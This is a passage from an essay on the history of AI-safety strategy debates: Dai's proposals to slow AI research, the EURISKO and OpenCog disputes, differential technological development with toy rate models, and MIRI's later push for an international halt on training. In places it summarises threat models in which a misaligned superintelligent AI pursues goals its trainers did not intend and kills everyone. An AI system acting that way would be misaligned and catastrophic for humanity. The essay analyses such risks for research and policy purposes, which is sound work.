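But one reader pointed out that this argument only persuades people who wouldn't settle for a "good enough" future. A builder who wants to cure diseases may be content with a future that is merely good. To alarm him, Dai would have to show that the likely outcome is terrible, which means returning to the disputed claims about what goals an AGI would have. The same reader thought those claims were still among the best arguments available.

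Another reader doubted that anyone could make AGI safe before there had been real progress towards dangerous AGI, just as nobody could have designed secure online banking before the internet. If so, some of the research Dai condemned was helping to solve the problem. A third compared Dai's reasoning to worrying that a sneeze might set off a chain of events that kills someone months later. Holding the sneeze back might do the same, so there is no point in trying. The comparison works only if nobody can tell whether the research is likely to increase or reduce the danger, and work on more capable AI does tend to produce more capable AI. The third reader also thought that powerful engineering tools might one day save people from somebody else's mistake.

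### Dai's five measures

A commenter asked what a typical researcher was supposed to do once Dai had convinced him. It was absurd to expect him to leave his field. If he avoided the topics that lead to impressive demonstrations, he would end up in a less prestigious job, with less influence over the next generation of students. Dai replied with five things that he and his readers could do:

- win over more AI researchers, who could make the case against AI progress more credible and back the group's own plans for a good outcome
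- convince the most promising researchers, especially young ones, to find other careers
- hire the most promising researchers to work in secret
- take the argument to funding agencies and policy makers
- publicise it widely enough that the most promising people never enter AI

The commenter said this missed the question. He had wanted a way for researchers to act on their new beliefs using their existing skills, without ruining their careers. Dai admitted he had misunderstood and called it a hard problem worth thinking about.

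The third measure drew the most suspicion. One reader thought secret progress was the worst kind, because nobody outside would catch the mistakes and the result would probably be bad for most people. Dai said he had in mind extremely promising researchers who accepted the argument but would not give up their life's work. Someone could pay them to continue in private, which would keep their results from the public and give others time to prepare if the work neared success. This might be worth the money for two or three people, but an organisation as small as the Singularity Institute could not have afforded more, and anyone who resigned would have taken their ideas with them.

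Other readers told Dai that his side looked like a doomsday cult and should earn some respect by publishing recognised AI work. He objected that gaining credibility this way would directly promote AI progress. He preferred to bring better arguments to the mainstream researchers who already took the Institute seriously.

One of them asked Dai whether he had risked anything or only talked. Dai said he had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on UDT and had argued against anyone publishing such papers, though he wanted to see his name in print as much as anybody. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is his proposal for how an agent should choose. Roughly, it tells the agent to follow whichever policy would have looked best before it observed anything. The Institute regarded decision theory as part of what a Friendly AI would need, so Dai was holding back work that his allies considered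 safety research.

### A lost program from the 1980s

LessWrong users had already argued over EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer in Russia proposed that readers rebuild it. EURISKO used heuristics, and it could also revise them and invent new ones. It had reportedly become world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. Lenat never released the code, and as far as the programmer knew, nobody had reproduced his results. The programmer argued that an open-source version would show whether they were real.

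Yudkowsky was glad that EURISKO's code was unpublished, and he did not think that rebuilding the program would be a service to the human species. He said that a Friendly AI would have to modify itself precisely, so its makers would need a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying, whereas EURISKO changed itself by throwing together whatever worked. He didn't claim that EURISKO had come close to danger, but he thought it was a first step on a path that "leads to shattered planets" if people follow it far enough.

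The programmer asked Yudkowsky whether he really believed that "ooh, cool" was such a short distance from "oh, shit". He said it depended on how cool. He thought anything even marginally cooler than all previous attempts had a noticeable chance of going wrong, and he did not know how many steps it would take.

A sceptic found it hard to feel alarmed about an AI takeover. He pointed to a 2005 paper by leading researchers, presented at one of the top machine learning conferences, in which a long and complicated learning algorithm controlled a monkey in a simulated playroom five squares wide, with a light switch and a bell. Someone replied that the brains of great apes and humans are very similar, yet humans achieve vastly more, so a lack of visible progress does not rule out a sudden jump. Another participant argued that any progress towards AGI without matching progress on Friendly AI was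 a step backwards, even if AGI was a hundred years off. Dai's post made the same argument at greater length three years later.

Readers also disagreed about secrecy. One mocked Yudkowsky's position as security by obscurity, the programmers' term for protecting a system only by hiding how it works. He wanted the good guys to know as much as the bad guys, so that they could have their own AGI ready in response. A comment, probably by Yudkowsky, in another copy of *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* describes the opposite policy. He discussed the safe path but made no effort to label the dangerous ones until somebody he could influence began to advocate them, because he expected plenty of idiots to use the warning as an instruction manual. The drawback is that programmers can't avoid a danger they have never heard of.

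In this case secrecy didn't last. A reader put Lenat's detailed papers online, and the programmer spent half an hour on them without finding out what the program's main loop looked like. Another reader found a thesis by Ken Haase, who claimed to have improved on EURISKO, and asked whether it would be irresponsible to post the link, adding that it was not hard to find. Years later, someone announced that Lenat's source code for an earlier program, and possibly for EURISKO too, had turned up in public archives. One participant had predicted in 2009 that such improvised systems were very likely a dead end, "even for destroying the world", and nothing terrible has come of this.

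One reader thought the warnings themselves were dangerous. He wrote that humanity was living on one planet with dwindling resources and everyone within weapon range of everyone else, and that it needed much smarter software to deal with its problems. If the best minds became afraid to build anything more ambitious than a social networking site, he argued, people might waste whatever chance of survival they had. This is a serious objection to relinquishment, which means giving up research on a technology because it is dangerous. It has less force against Dai, who did not expect to stop AI progress and only hoped "to slow it down some". A delay of a few years could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, but it would not permanently deprive humanity of the technology.

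### Advice to a friend

In January 2010, Armstrong asked readers of *Advice for AI makers* what to tell a friend who was about to throw himself into AI programming and wanted to know how to make his system safer (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong thought the friend was unlikely to have any major success. In an addendum, he called "don't do it" vital and good advice, but said the friend was unlikely to follow it.

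Several people gave advice anyway. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, suggested that anyone who wanted a useful tool should first learn statistics and machine learning, and that anyone who wanted a self-improving AI should study fundamental mathematics and computer science and leave AI programming alone. Another reader proposed connecting the computer to a device that the program could switch on to kill the programmer, and giving the program a strong incentive to do so. The reasoning was that if the friend was terrified before every test, everyone else would probably be safe.

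Paul Crowley defended the plain warning. He thought that even a small reduction in the chance of the friend going ahead would do more good than any safety tip, and that offering tips would weaken the warning. Write *p* for the chance that the friend goes ahead and *r* for the danger if he does, so that the total danger is *pr*. A warning that lowers *p* by *d* removes *dr* of the danger. Tips that make the project safer by a fraction *f* remove *fpr*. The warning is therefore better when

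*d* / *p* > *f*.

If a warning lowers the chance that the friend goes ahead from 95% to 90%, it does as much good as tips that remove about 5% of the danger. Nobody in the thread had tips that would clearly do even that much. But if the friend wouldn't listen at all, *d* would be zero, and any useful tip would be better than repeating the warning.

Crowley compared the warning to the advice that novice cryptographers should never design their own ciphers. Armstrong replied that this was exactly the wrong comparison, because his friend was coming to AI from mathematical cryptography. Another reader worried that people write ciphers all the time despite the advice. A rule against ever running a self-improving AI would also forbid Friendly AI, so everyone would know that somebody had to break it. Each programmer would then find it easier to believe he was the exception.

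Yudkowsky's own comment was discouraging, but it did not tell the friend to stop. He wrote that Friendly AI would take several geniuses a decade or two, and that there was no quick fix. He considered AGI in general less difficult but still very hard, and thought this difficulty was why "the hordes of would-be meddling dabblers haven't killed us all already".

### Readers were harsher than the Institute

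In Armstrong's thread, Dai asked how the Institute could persuade anyone to give up building an AGI while its own research director was helping to build one. He meant Goertzel, whom he still thought of as the Institute's director of research and who had become involved in an AI project at Xiamen University with a grant from the Chinese government. Dai had asked something similar before without getting an answer, and he wondered whether readers should publicly accuse the Institute of not taking existential risk seriously. He expected this to hurt the Institute but thought it might strengthen the people inside who agreed with him.

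Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". A reader asked how much of this harmlessness came from thinking sensibly about the danger and how much from being unable to succeed. Yudkowsky replied that it was entirely the second. He therefore tolerated OpenCog because he expected it to fail on its own, not because he approved of Goertzel's work. That reason would not have applied if he had thought OpenCog might work.

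Readers who shared his view of the danger were less confident that OpenCog would fail, or perhaps just blunter. According to Goertzel's 2010 essay on the IEET website, people influenced by the Institute swamped the comments on a post about the project. They told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped his work would fail. One wrote that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety would be "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection to the Institute, but he said that a group of others had commented in the same spirit and that some people had emailed him similar messages.

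He understood their reasoning, writing that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects or even publish theory about how to build them. The comments seem not to have persuaded him, since they led him to write an essay about why he did not accept the idea. They did not harm his work as an adviser to the Institute, which he said was "going great".

The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) wanted less capability research, as Muehlhauser told Wang in 2012, but it was not campaigning against AGI projects. In a 2010 paper, it described its work as research, education and conferences. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser and others ran workshops and tested different kinds of outreach. A commenter on Dai's 2012 post joked that the organisation was really the Singularity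 Institute *against* Artificial Intelligence. Another suggested, fairly accurately, that it was for or against AI depending on which seemed the better idea after consideration.

### What counts as AI progress?

Someone who wants to slow AI progress has to say what it includes. A reader asked Dai whether he would count statistics, machine learning, theoretical work, self-driving cars or speech recognition. The reader wanted a Schelling point, a line that people would expect each other to choose without negotiating. Dai conceded that there did not seem to be one. His argument applied even to fields nobody would call AI, such as computer hardware, because faster chips also bring the deadline closer. Any researcher could therefore object that other fields were just as dangerous and ask why Dai was singling him out. Dai was not sure what to do about this. The reader replied that Dai should then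 pick an arbitrary point and defend it, but did not suggest one.

The same problem had come up in the EURISKO thread. One participant suggested restricting a self-improving program to proving mathematical theorems, so that it could do little harm and might help with Friendly AI. Another warned that people could adapt its methods for other purposes. The first replied that this was an argument against working on, or even talking about, any kind of AI.

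The difficulty of defining "AI progress" is a bigger problem for some of Dai's measures than for others. A legislature can't ban AI progress without defining it, and a broad definition would cover most of computer science. But someone trying to talk a brilliant student out of an AGI career can make a rough judgement about one person and one project without a definition, as Robert Pollack did when he objected to Paul Berg's virus experiment.

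### Asking others to stop

Another reader thought relinquishment had practically no chance of working, especially if the message was that everyone else should give up the technology and let the Institute develop it. He thought this would look like complete hypocrisy, and suggested splitting the organisation, at least cosmetically, into campaigners against AI and a separate team that built it.

Dai was not very vulnerable to this charge himself, since he had for years opposed the Institute's plan to build Friendly AI. But the arguments he was asking people to listen to came mostly from the Institute and its supporters. His idea of hiring researchers to work in secret would also have looked especially bad to a builder being told to find another career. A cosmetic split would have made things worse once anyone noticed it. The charge would lose its force only if the Institute stopped planning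 to build an AI.

Even a sincere request to stop AGI research tends to persuade the more careful researchers. If ten equally capable groups each have a 1% chance per year of finding the key idea, the expected wait is ten years. If two of them stop, the wait rises to 12.5 years. But if those two were the only careful groups, the chance that a careful group finishes first falls from 20% to zero. If a careful group would have built something safe, the extra two and a half years are not worth that loss.

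Dai could reply that caution isn't enough, as his argument assumes. If solving the value problem will take several decades, a careful group that finishes AGI in ten years won't have a solution either, and the extra time matters more than the group's good intentions. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a builder could achieve by being careful, which also divided Fox and Sotala from Yudkowsky.

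Goertzel had a different objection to stopping his work. In the last part of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he argued that a rough intuition can start a project but rarely stop someone else's, because getting other people's work banned in a modern democracy takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of public hysteria. His own intuition about OpenCog was strong enough to attract people who wanted to help him, but he did not think the Institute's intuition about the danger would be enough to halt the project. He acknowledged that Muehlhauser had never said he wanted to halt it.

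Goertzel's position is hard to dispute as a description of politics in 2012. It is less convincing as a principle, because an AGI that went wrong could kill people who had never agreed to take part, whereas a failed start-up loses its investors' money. His standard is also much higher than most of Dai's measures require. Berg gave up his experiment without requiring proof, and a funding agency can turn down a grant application on a suspicion. Only a ban needs something close to an ironclad case, and in 2012 Muehlhauser admitted that nobody at the Institute had published one.

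### Why Yudkowsky did not ask for a ban in 2008

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky did not expect the unanimity needed to halt a technology, but he thought a majority could slow one down and a local effort could speed one up. He suggested asking how much people could actually speed up or slow down each technology, and which they would prefer to see arrive first. This approach, called differential technological development, allows for slowing AI a little, as Dai wanted to do.

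Regulation also seemed premature to him because he had a low opinion of the people trying to build AGI. A campaign would have spent decades persuading legislators to stop projects he considered hopeless, without bringing anyone closer to Friendly AI. He thought those years would be better spent on research.

As Goertzel read him, Nick Bostrom later became a more prominent advocate of state control. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers. MIRI, however, continued to put most of its effort into technical work.

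### An international halt

By the end of 2020, MIRI had announced that its leaders thought the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile, AI companies were making rapid progress with very large neural networks, and in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4. A week later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months.

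Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little. In an article in *Time* that month, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wrote that states should track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He had once dismissed unanimity as impossible and still did not claim it was likely, but he had concluded that nothing else would work in the time left.

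MIRI adopted the same aim in its mission and strategy update of January 2024. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international effort to hold back the most advanced systems. MIRI would therefore put policy first, public communication second and its own research third. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, officials and the public had also been more willing to discuss the danger than MIRI had expected. MIRI did not expect governments to agree to a halt, but it thought the attempt was worthwhile.

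Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the longer argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it performs well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, so what it ends up pursuing may resemble what they wanted only in the situations they trained it on. They can correct a mistake in a weak system. Once a system is strong enough to kill everyone, they get no second attempt, and nothing they learned from weaker systems guarantees that the first will succeed. The book concludes that it makes no difference which company or country builds such a system first, so a careful builder is no safer than a careless one.

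Dai had been unable to find a clear boundary around AI progress, and in 2012 faster chips were one more reason it lacked one. Yudkowsky could later draw a boundary around large training runs. By 2023, the most capable systems needed thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could count these chips because they came from very few factories and sat in buildings that used enormous amounts of electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

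Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit gradually stops protecting anyone. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the ceiling on training runs to fall over time, and the book also proposes a ban on publishing research on more efficient methods. The ban raises the reader's question to Dai about statistics and theoretical work again, since somebody would have to decide which papers it covers.

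MIRI's technical governance researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. It proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs, inspect large collections of chips and restrict some kinds of research. These limits would apply to every developer in the member states, so the treaty would avoid the worst effect of voluntary restraint, which is that only careful developers slow down. Member states would still have to deal with countries that refused to join.

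As of late 2026, MIRI still holds that governments should stop everyone from building superintelligence, including the companies that say they take the danger most seriously. It no longer plans to build one itself, so builders can't accuse it of trying to stop competitors to its own project. MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand far better how to make such a machine safe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time to make some humans more intelligent so that they can work on the problem, which is close to what Dai had preferred to the Institute's original plan.

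## Whether helping builders speeds up safety or capability

The case for a halt depends on comparing how soon companies will build superintelligence with how soon anyone will know how to make it safe. People in the earlier dispute made the same comparison, usually without numbers. Paying OpenCog's programmers, warning a researcher at Google or hiring a mathematician for Friendly AI could each change how soon people could build an AGI, how soon they could make one safe, or both.

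### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought that people probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

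He also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually anyway, and that it could reduce other dangers, for instance by helping to develop defences against nanotechnology sooner, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. AGI builders could therefore use the paper that introduced the principle to argue for working faster. Yudkowsky had wanted to rush towards AI in 2000 on much the same reasoning.

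The Institute applied the idea within AI. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called for differential intellectual progress, in which work on AI safety outpaces work on capability. They chose the word "intellectual" because much of the safety work they had in mind was philosophy and mathematics. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik extended the idea to spreading philosophical sophistication and cosmopolitan attitudes in society, which he hoped would ease an arms race between AI developers.

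### Two rates

Suppose that making an AGI safe takes *S* researcher-years, and that safety researchers complete *s* of them each year. Building an AGI takes *C* researcher-years, and builders complete *c* a year. Safety is ready first if

*S* / *s* < *C* / *c*.

An action that raises both rates improves this comparison only if it raises *s* by a larger percentage than *c*.

All four positions involve claims about these quantities. Yudkowsky planned to build Friendly AI before anyone else built AGI, and he assumed that a very small *s* could be enough if the team was good and its competitors were not. A partnership with Goertzel would be worthwhile only if experiments with OpenCog raised *s* by a larger percentage than the extra programming raised *c*. Muehlhauser hoped that outreach would move people from capability to safety, and Dai wanted to lower *c* directly.

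The numbers below are invented. Safety needs 60 researcher-years and has three researchers, while capability needs 3,000 and has 200 builders.

| Action | *s* | *c* | Safety ready | AGI ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 200 | 20 years | 15 years |
| One builder moves to safety | 4 | 199 | 15.0 years | 15.1 years |
| A joint project adds 1 to safety and 100 to capability | 4 | 300 | 15 years | 10 years |
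| Capability slows by 30% | 3 | 140 | 20 years | 21.4 years |

The joint project brings both dates forward by five years, so safety still arrives five years after capability. But catching up now takes two more safety researchers instead of one, because tying with 300 builders takes six researchers, up from four with the original 200. In the original field, slowing capability by 30% puts safety ahead, but more than fifty builders would have to stop work before safety led. Recruiting a single builder to safety also puts it ahead, but only just.

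Recruitment looks so strong because the safety field is tiny. One person is 0.5% of the builders and a third of the safety researchers. If safety had thirty researchers and 600 researcher-years of work to do, the work would still take 20 years, but one more person would save only about eight months. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI* (2013), a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, similarly argued that the Friendly AI field was so small that a little extra money, influence or talent would matter more than a relatively large change in the speed of other AI research.

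Joint projects also pass the test very easily when the field is tiny. A project that adds a single safety researcher passes even if it adds 66 builders. A large percentage gain also doesn't mean that safety is close to ready. If *S* is 600 and there are still only three researchers, recruiting a builder cuts the wait for safety from 200 years to 150, while AGI still arrives in about 15.

The same commenter would have applied a stricter test. He thought that even an innovation that sped up Friendly AI twice as much as AI in general would probably be a bad idea, unless Friendly AI required it. This makes sense if some safety work takes a long time no matter how many people work on it.

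### Work that more people can't hurry

Yudkowsky expected Friendly AI to depend on mathematical insights that build on one another, so researchers couldn't easily divide the work. He thought people building an unfriendly AI could more easily work in parallel and cobble the pieces together. In his 2013 post, he concluded that slower economic growth was probably good news for Friendly AI, and wrote that he would rather have a default deadline of 2055 than 2035.

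In the simple model, a general slowdown doesn't help. As one reader pointed out, if both rates halve, safety takes 40 years and AGI takes 30, so AGI still arrives first. But suppose safety needs at least 25 years of thought and AGI is 20 years away. A recession that delays AGI by ten years would give the theorists time to finish, as long as it didn't also slow them down.

Some readers doubted that economic growth would leave safety research behind. One noted that semiconductor research already had all the money it could use, whereas Friendly AI research did not, so extra wealth might speed up Friendly AI research more. Another argued that institutions such as peer review already let people divide up work that looks sequential. A third put the chance that all the assumptions held below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look impossible by listing enough supposedly necessary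 steps, and that a moon landing would fail the same test. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid chance opportunities to promote growth. He wasn't proposing a campaign against growth, and thought one would have very little effect.

Nate Soares illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In his example, making an AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, regardless of who does them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI forward by two years would leave too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it completed all 900 years of the divisible work. Soares therefore rejected the common defence that a project is good on balance if it advances safety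 more than capability.

His argument is a strong objection to the joint project in the table, which brings AGI forward to ten years from now. If any part of safety research takes twelve years of thought that can't be sped up, no number of new safety researchers could finish it in time. But a reader asked whether parts of building an AGI might also be impossible to speed up. If so, a project that speeds up only the safety and AGI research that can be divided among more people may hardly change when AGI arrives.

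Slowing capability can also help even if it doesn't change which technology comes first. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that a delay gives more time to every risk-reduction effort already under way. Some of those efforts are political, and the researcher-years in *S* don't include them.

### People, prototypes and goodwill

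A builder who changes sides won't necessarily be good at safety research. Yudkowsky thought hardly any builders could do the work he wanted. If the recruit in the table is only a fifth as productive as an existing safety researcher, safety work takes 18.75 years and still finishes well after AGI arrives. Builders also vary in productivity, and losing one who did the work of ten would delay AGI by about nine months. If his employer replaces him, the case for recruiting him to safety is only slightly weaker, because nearly all the benefit comes from his new work, but there is no longer any benefit in persuading him merely to resign.

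The model also assumes that safety researchers can start on all their work now. Wang had told Muehlhauser that he couldn't see what they could do without "baby AGIs" to study, and modern AI partly supports this view. One commenter on Soares's note gave the example of interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network has learned. He wrote that people can't interpret the visual patterns detected by a small network trained on handwritten digits but can mostly interpret those detected by a large one trained on photographs.

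Suppose 20 of the 60 researcher-years of safety work require a prototype that builders will have only when 80% of their work is done. At the original rate, they reach that point after 12 years and finish an AGI three years later. Doing the remaining safety work in those three years takes about seven researchers. With 300 builders, the interval shrinks to two years and the work takes ten researchers. If capability research slows by 30%, the interval lasts 4.3 years and five researchers are enough. Even if Wang was right about prototypes, faster capability research would leave people less time to learn from them. A partnership could still help by giving safety researchers early access, or by getting the builders to agree to slow down once the prototype exists.

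Another commenter thought the interval between understanding roughly how an AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence was very important. He guessed that each doubling of it might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. He suggested that keeping the systems people use close to the limit of what is technically possible might help, which would be a reason to do some capability research. Someone replied that the interval would probably be negative, because people would build a superintelligence before they understood what was in it.

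The commenter who valued the interval also thought that a project's effect on when AGI arrives often matters less than its effect on the attitudes of the people who will build it. This is a particular problem for attempts to slow research. A campaign that slows the builders in the table by 1% delays AGI by less than two months. If it also offends the one builder who would have moved to safety, safety takes 20 years instead of 15. Goertzel wrote an essay in reply to the people who told him they hoped his work would fail, but they are not known to have delayed anything. Partnerships can also damage credibility, which was Dai's complaint about the Institute's tie to Goertzel.

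### The OpenCog grant

If the two programmers whom the Institute paid to work on OpenCog did 1.5 researcher-years of work in a year, they completed 0.05% of the 3,000 researcher-years that capability requires in the example and brought AGI about three days closer. To make up for this, the partnership had to complete 0.05% of the safety work, or about a week and a half of one person's time. It probably did, if only through the staff's analysis of open-source AGI and the nine proposals that Pitt later wrote with Goertzel.

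The grant may also have attracted other people to capability research. If Google's eleven students each worked for three months in the summer of 2008, they did nearly three researcher-years of work, more than the Institute's own programmers did in a year. According to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), the most successful students took "summer sized chunks" that were worthwhile in themselves. Yudkowsky thought this kind of division favoured capability. Some of these students would presumably have written other software that summer without OpenCog, so not all their work can be attributed to the grant.

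A striking result could have attracted far more labour than that. A commenter on *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* said that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, began with two or three people, and that IBM invested heavily once it saw serious potential.

Averaging the grant's effect over 200 builders obscures the most important case, in which Goertzel's design was roughly right. Only then could OpenCog bring AGI much closer, and most of the other builders would have been working on the wrong thing. If his own team had five people, the Singularity Institute's programmers made it 30% larger. To keep pace, safety research would also have had to grow by 30%, or nearly one more full-time researcher in a field of three. The Institute's announcement named two new programmers but no new safety researcher. Anyone who believed in Goertzel's design should therefore have asked for much more safety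 work in return for the money.

OpenCog does not seem to have come close to AGI. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented roughly 40% of the design. He warned that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of a brain's abilities, particularly since the team had chosen which parts to build largely based on what Novamente's application projects needed. The grant probably did little to speed up AGI. It also did little for safety, because the planned machine ethics experiments required a working system.

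The grant's main drawback was probably that the money could have paid for safety research instead. Two people doing 1.5 researcher-years of useful work on Friendly AI would have completed 2.5% of *S*, fifty times the share of *C* that the programmers completed. This assumes that the Institute could have found two such researchers, who were scarce. With hindsight, the grant looks like a poor use of scarce money but not dangerous.

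### What to publish

Publishing a result can help both kinds of researcher at once. Suppose a paper saves safety researchers six years of work and builders 300. This cuts both *S* and *C* by 10%, so safety takes 18 years, AGI takes 13.5, and their ratio stays the same. If the paper saves builders only six years of work, AGI arrives eleven days sooner and publication is clearly worthwhile. If it saves them 600, AGI arrives in 12 years and publication makes matters worse.

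Nobody knows these figures in advance, and they probably vary greatly between papers. Soares thought unusual theoretical work was less likely than mainstream work to bring AGI closer, but could bring it much closer if it did. A mainstream result usually matters less, because someone else would have found it within a few months or years. He wanted both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they published.

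Some methods are useful for safety and capability for the same reason. One example is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. A commenter told Soares that many scalable oversight methods also improve capability if they work well. A system that does what its supervisors want on harder tasks is both easier to control and a better product. Some plans for making AI safe depend on these methods, so refusing to develop them would hinder those plans.

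Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* includes the question of which open problems are safe to discuss. The commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most of them, given what was already published. Dai was more cautious and withheld papers on his decision theory. Yudkowsky extended this caution to economics. In his 2013 post, he said he had ideas for making countries richer but was somewhat reluctant to promote anything that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded.

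Secrecy also slows safety research. In a very small field, a theorist can send a draft to most of the people who would use it for safety, so keeping it private does little harm at first. But the field can't easily grow if newcomers have nothing to read. Researchers may do better to choose problems whose solutions are of little use to builders. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant favored work on giving an AI the right values over work on stable self-improvement, partly because the work on values would be less useful for building an unfriendly AI.

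### Objections to the principle

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development doesn't require anyone to prevent a technology forever, because even one that is certain to arrive can arrive before or after the means of controlling it. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the EA Forum, notes that he discussed the objection that trying to influence technological progress is futile if people will eventually develop every feasible technology.

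Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thought Bostrom had given up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop, without any direct ban. Nielsen also pointed to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines and which the United States pressed to restrict its sales to China. Slowing research is more practical when the research depends on something only one company can supply.

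He was more troubled by how hard it is to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. A missile shield protects a country, but may also make it more willing to strike first. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with a superintelligence, or it might let companies and governments influence their thoughts. Some well-informed people had told him that such interfaces were obviously defensive, while others had said they were obviously offensive.

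AGI itself raises the same problem. Bostrom counted superintelligence as protective in 2002, but Nielsen suspected that few people would do so in 2024. He wondered whether opinion had changed because people now worried publicly about AI and no longer about nanotechnology. He also found it at least plausible that superintelligence would be essential for defence. Goertzel could have called OpenCog protective on similar grounds, and nobody could use the model to show that he was wrong, because they would first have to decide what counts as safety work. Nielsen recommended regular, independent reassessment, which seems wise because researchers who enjoy building AI have a motive to overestimate how much their work contributes to safety.

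He also points out that making one AI respect human values doesn't make an enemy's AI respect them. Having a safety method ready first therefore helps only if the people who build AGI adopt it, and a method they don't trust or can't fit into their design may make no difference. Persuasion and partnership therefore have a value that the model leaves out, because someone who has worked with builders for years may be able to get them to adopt a method they would ignore from a stranger.

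By 2025 and 2026, people were considering how the principle would apply once AI systems do much of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI that can substitute for human researchers will compress decades of progress into years or months. This strengthens the case for doing protective work early, because people would have little time to develop a missing safeguard once the danger had appeared. But faster research alone doesn't put safety ahead. If AI labour multiplies both rates in the example by ten, safety takes two years and AGI takes one and a half. Safety finishes first only if its share of the combined labour rises from about 1.5% to more than 2%, and the extra labour is as useful for safety as for capability.

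That last condition may not hold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour or the means to divide and coordinate it. It gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example of a tool that lets one project use more labour at once. If such tools work well for programming but badly for conceptual problems, they will strengthen Soares's objection, because they will help builders most. The objection weakens if the tools also let people divide up conceptual work.

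One reader of Soares's note was more hopeful. He expected AI to improve slowly enough that people could make a roughly human-level system safe with imperfect methods, then use it to help work out how to make the next one safe. This is a better argument for working with builders than OpenCog's results provide, because safety researchers would need the builders' latest systems. But safety would have to stay ahead at every step, which he thought would probably require, in practice, an agreement not to develop AI more powerful than people knew how to align.

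## From AGI projects to mainstream machine learning

Anyone who wants safety research to stay ahead of AGI builders has to know who they are. For most of its history, the Singularity Institute had dealt with Goertzel and a few others who said openly that they wanted to build an AGI. Mainstream machine learning researchers had mostly ignored this group, and the Institute had done little to reach those researchers. Its lack of outreach became hard to justify after the autumn of 2012.

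### A contest in sorting photographs

That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. A neural network consists of many simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs are mostly right. Given five guesses per photograph, the Toronto network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. It learned the categories from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, without hand-written descriptions of what to look for. Training took roughly six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

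The basic training method was decades old. It now worked much better largely because of more data and faster chips, so adding more of both might improve it further.

Google was already investing. In June 2012 its researchers described a network trained on ten million frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores. The frames had no labels, but one unit had come to respond strongly to cats' faces. Google hired Ray Kurzweil that December, and in March 2013 it bought the small company that Hinton and his two students had set up. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, whose founders did want to build an AGI and were training neural networks to do it. After that, it made little sense to treat AGI builders and machine-learning researchers as separate groups.

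OpenCog and its peers had no comparable results on any test that outsiders recognised. Goertzel had warned that an unfinished design would show little of what the whole could do, but it is hard to raise money to finish a design that shows nothing until it is nearly complete. Neural networks improved gradually, and each improvement attracted more researchers and funding. This was close to Yudkowsky's picture of a community accumulating tricks that happen to work, except that its members were now some of the ablest people in the field.

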